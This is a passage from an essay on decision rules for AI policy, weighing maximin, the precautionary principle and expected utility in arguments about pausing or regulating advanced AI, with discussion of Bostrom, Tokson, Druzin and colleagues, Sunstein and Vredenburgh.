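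Leaving out future generations makes a great difference, because they would lose everything through extinction but perhaps very little through a delay. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs, from humanity's point of view, the one-off danger of deploying advanced AI against the other dangers that accumulate during a delay. It finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but it has still provoked strong opposition. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, fears being killed by AI before reaching 65, so growing older doesn't lead everyone to favour a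 faster launch.

Bostrom also points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours building sooner. The maximin rule favours a pause in the original table because it compares worst outcomes, but Rawls's maximin criterion of fair distribution may count against a pause because it gives priority to the worst-off people. A defender of the pause could answer that poor children have whole lives to lose, and that nobody knows whether poor people would receive the new medicines.

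### From worst cases to a duty to regulate

Some legal scholars have used worst-case reasoning to argue for AI regulation. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson explicitly recommends maximin and calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that requires it.

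The argument explicitly relies on likelihood. It requires a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm", and Tokson cites a survey in which most experts put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. Tokson also argues that forecasters can estimate the chance of each step towards extinction from related events and multiply the results. If they can do that well, the knowledge condition fails and there is less need for maximin. Even if their estimates are only rough, they are still using a probability to decide that the danger should be considered.

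Tokson's recommendation also differs from what maximin implies. His example of a good policy is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers and that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Such rules meet the small-gains condition much more easily than a pause does, because we would give up far less by adopting them. But they would make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, and a lower chance of the worst outcome doesn't count in a policy's favor under maximin, as with the captain in fog. Tokson's case for the rules is stronger as an argument that the reduction in risk is worth what we would give up, and he accepts that uncertain benefits could outweigh uncertain harms.

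*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, a duty it derives from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Critics of regulation reply that AI's benefits are certain while its existential dangers are speculative. The paper answers with the Anti-Catastrophe Principle from Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), which supports precautions against potentially catastrophic risks that cannot be assigned a probability. It also distinguishes cost-benefit tests, which assess whether a precaution is worth its cost, from cost-effectiveness tests, which identify only the cheapest way to achieve the aim.

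That distinction helps a government choose between two equally protective rules, but not decide how much protection to seek. If a long pause were the only effective measure, it would be the cheapest effective measure however much it cost. The cost-effectiveness test therefore can't replace the small-gains condition.

Druzin and colleagues say experts generally agree that the risk is "non-zero", but if any non-zero risk were enough, almost any imagined catastrophe would qualify. Their argument therefore needs their stronger claim that the chance is "non-trivial". One of the rulings they cite similarly applies a state's duty of care where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Both phrases imply a threshold without specifying it. They also say that no aim could justify developing AI if the result were human extinction. This is convincing as a judgment about the outcome, but a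 government deciding what to allow has to judge the risk of that outcome.

The right to life can also support building AI. Druzin and colleagues note that the UN agency UNESCO encouraged governments to use AI to protect that right, for example by limiting disease outbreaks. If a pause allowed a preventable epidemic, the same right would count against the pause. Their argument therefore supports a duty to assess and regulate AI more strongly than a duty to stop it.

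### Sunstein's own answer

Sunstein's later discussion gives more weight to the downsides of precautions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

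Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and what the chooser would lose by following maximin. Neither question requires probabilities, and together they amount to a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to use the rule. In the original AI table, the worst cases differ by 1,000 and the best cases by 100, so the answers give some support to a pause. With the other catastrophe added, the worst cases are the same and building has the better best case, so the answers favour building. Sunstein can avoid probabilities once he has a list of possible outcomes, but the answers still depend on which outcomes are on it.

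Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare and that regulators can often give a range, such as 1% to 5%. In the original table, every probability in that range is below the break-even point of 9%, so building has the higher expected utility. If the gain from building were 10 instead of 100, the break-even point would be just under 1%, and pausing would be better throughout the range. In either case, a government that trusted the range wouldn't need to know the exact probability, but it would need to know how much the benefits were worth.

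Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a "genuine" catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait for more information. He includes AI among his examples. "Genuine" presumably excludes fantasies, so his conclusion, like Gardiner's, needs some standard of plausibility. Sunstein also observes that two examples earlier writers used for maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. This is a reason to recheck the list of worst cases as evidence comes in, though it doesn't show that AI is safe.

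### One decision or many?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a different problem in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who analyse "survival stories", or ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. In one such story, people ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh argues that whether the precautionary principle supports such a ban depends on how many decisions we consider together. She interprets the principle as forbidding policies with a "suitable likelihood" of very serious harm, which makes the likelihood judgment explicit.

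Suppose each of 1,000 new AI systems has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and regulators ignore any risk below 1%. They may approve each system separately, although the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%. If they consider all 1,000 together, they may ban them all. Vredenburgh thinks the principle might even require them to build a system when they consider it separately, because its benefits are significant and its risk is tiny. The same difficulty arises in the example of the 500,000 towns deciding about a dangerous chemical.

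The difficulty comes mainly from the threshold for calling a catastrophe realistic. If the total gain of 100 is spread evenly over the 1,000 systems, each brings 0.1, and its break-even probability is about one in 10,000. Each system is then a borderline case under expected utility, much as the whole set is. Maximin is more vulnerable, because a regulator who assesses one system at a time may call a catastrophe unrealistic every time.

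Vredenburgh adds that some dangers build up gradually. As organisations come to depend on connected AI systems, society may become fragile without anyone noticing, as the banking system did before the financial crisis. No single decision to build would then correspond to the first column of the AI table. She doubts politicians will take a long enough view, given how they have responded to climate change.

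The losses from a pause add up in the same way. About five million people die each month, but AI could prevent only some of those deaths, so a one-month delay may seem worth accepting for the sake of safety. At the end of the month, another month may seem just as reasonable. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent in this way, with each generation of leaders finding its own reasons to wait. A government that applies the small-gains condition one month at a time could end up pausing for decades, even if it would have rejected a pause of that length at the start.
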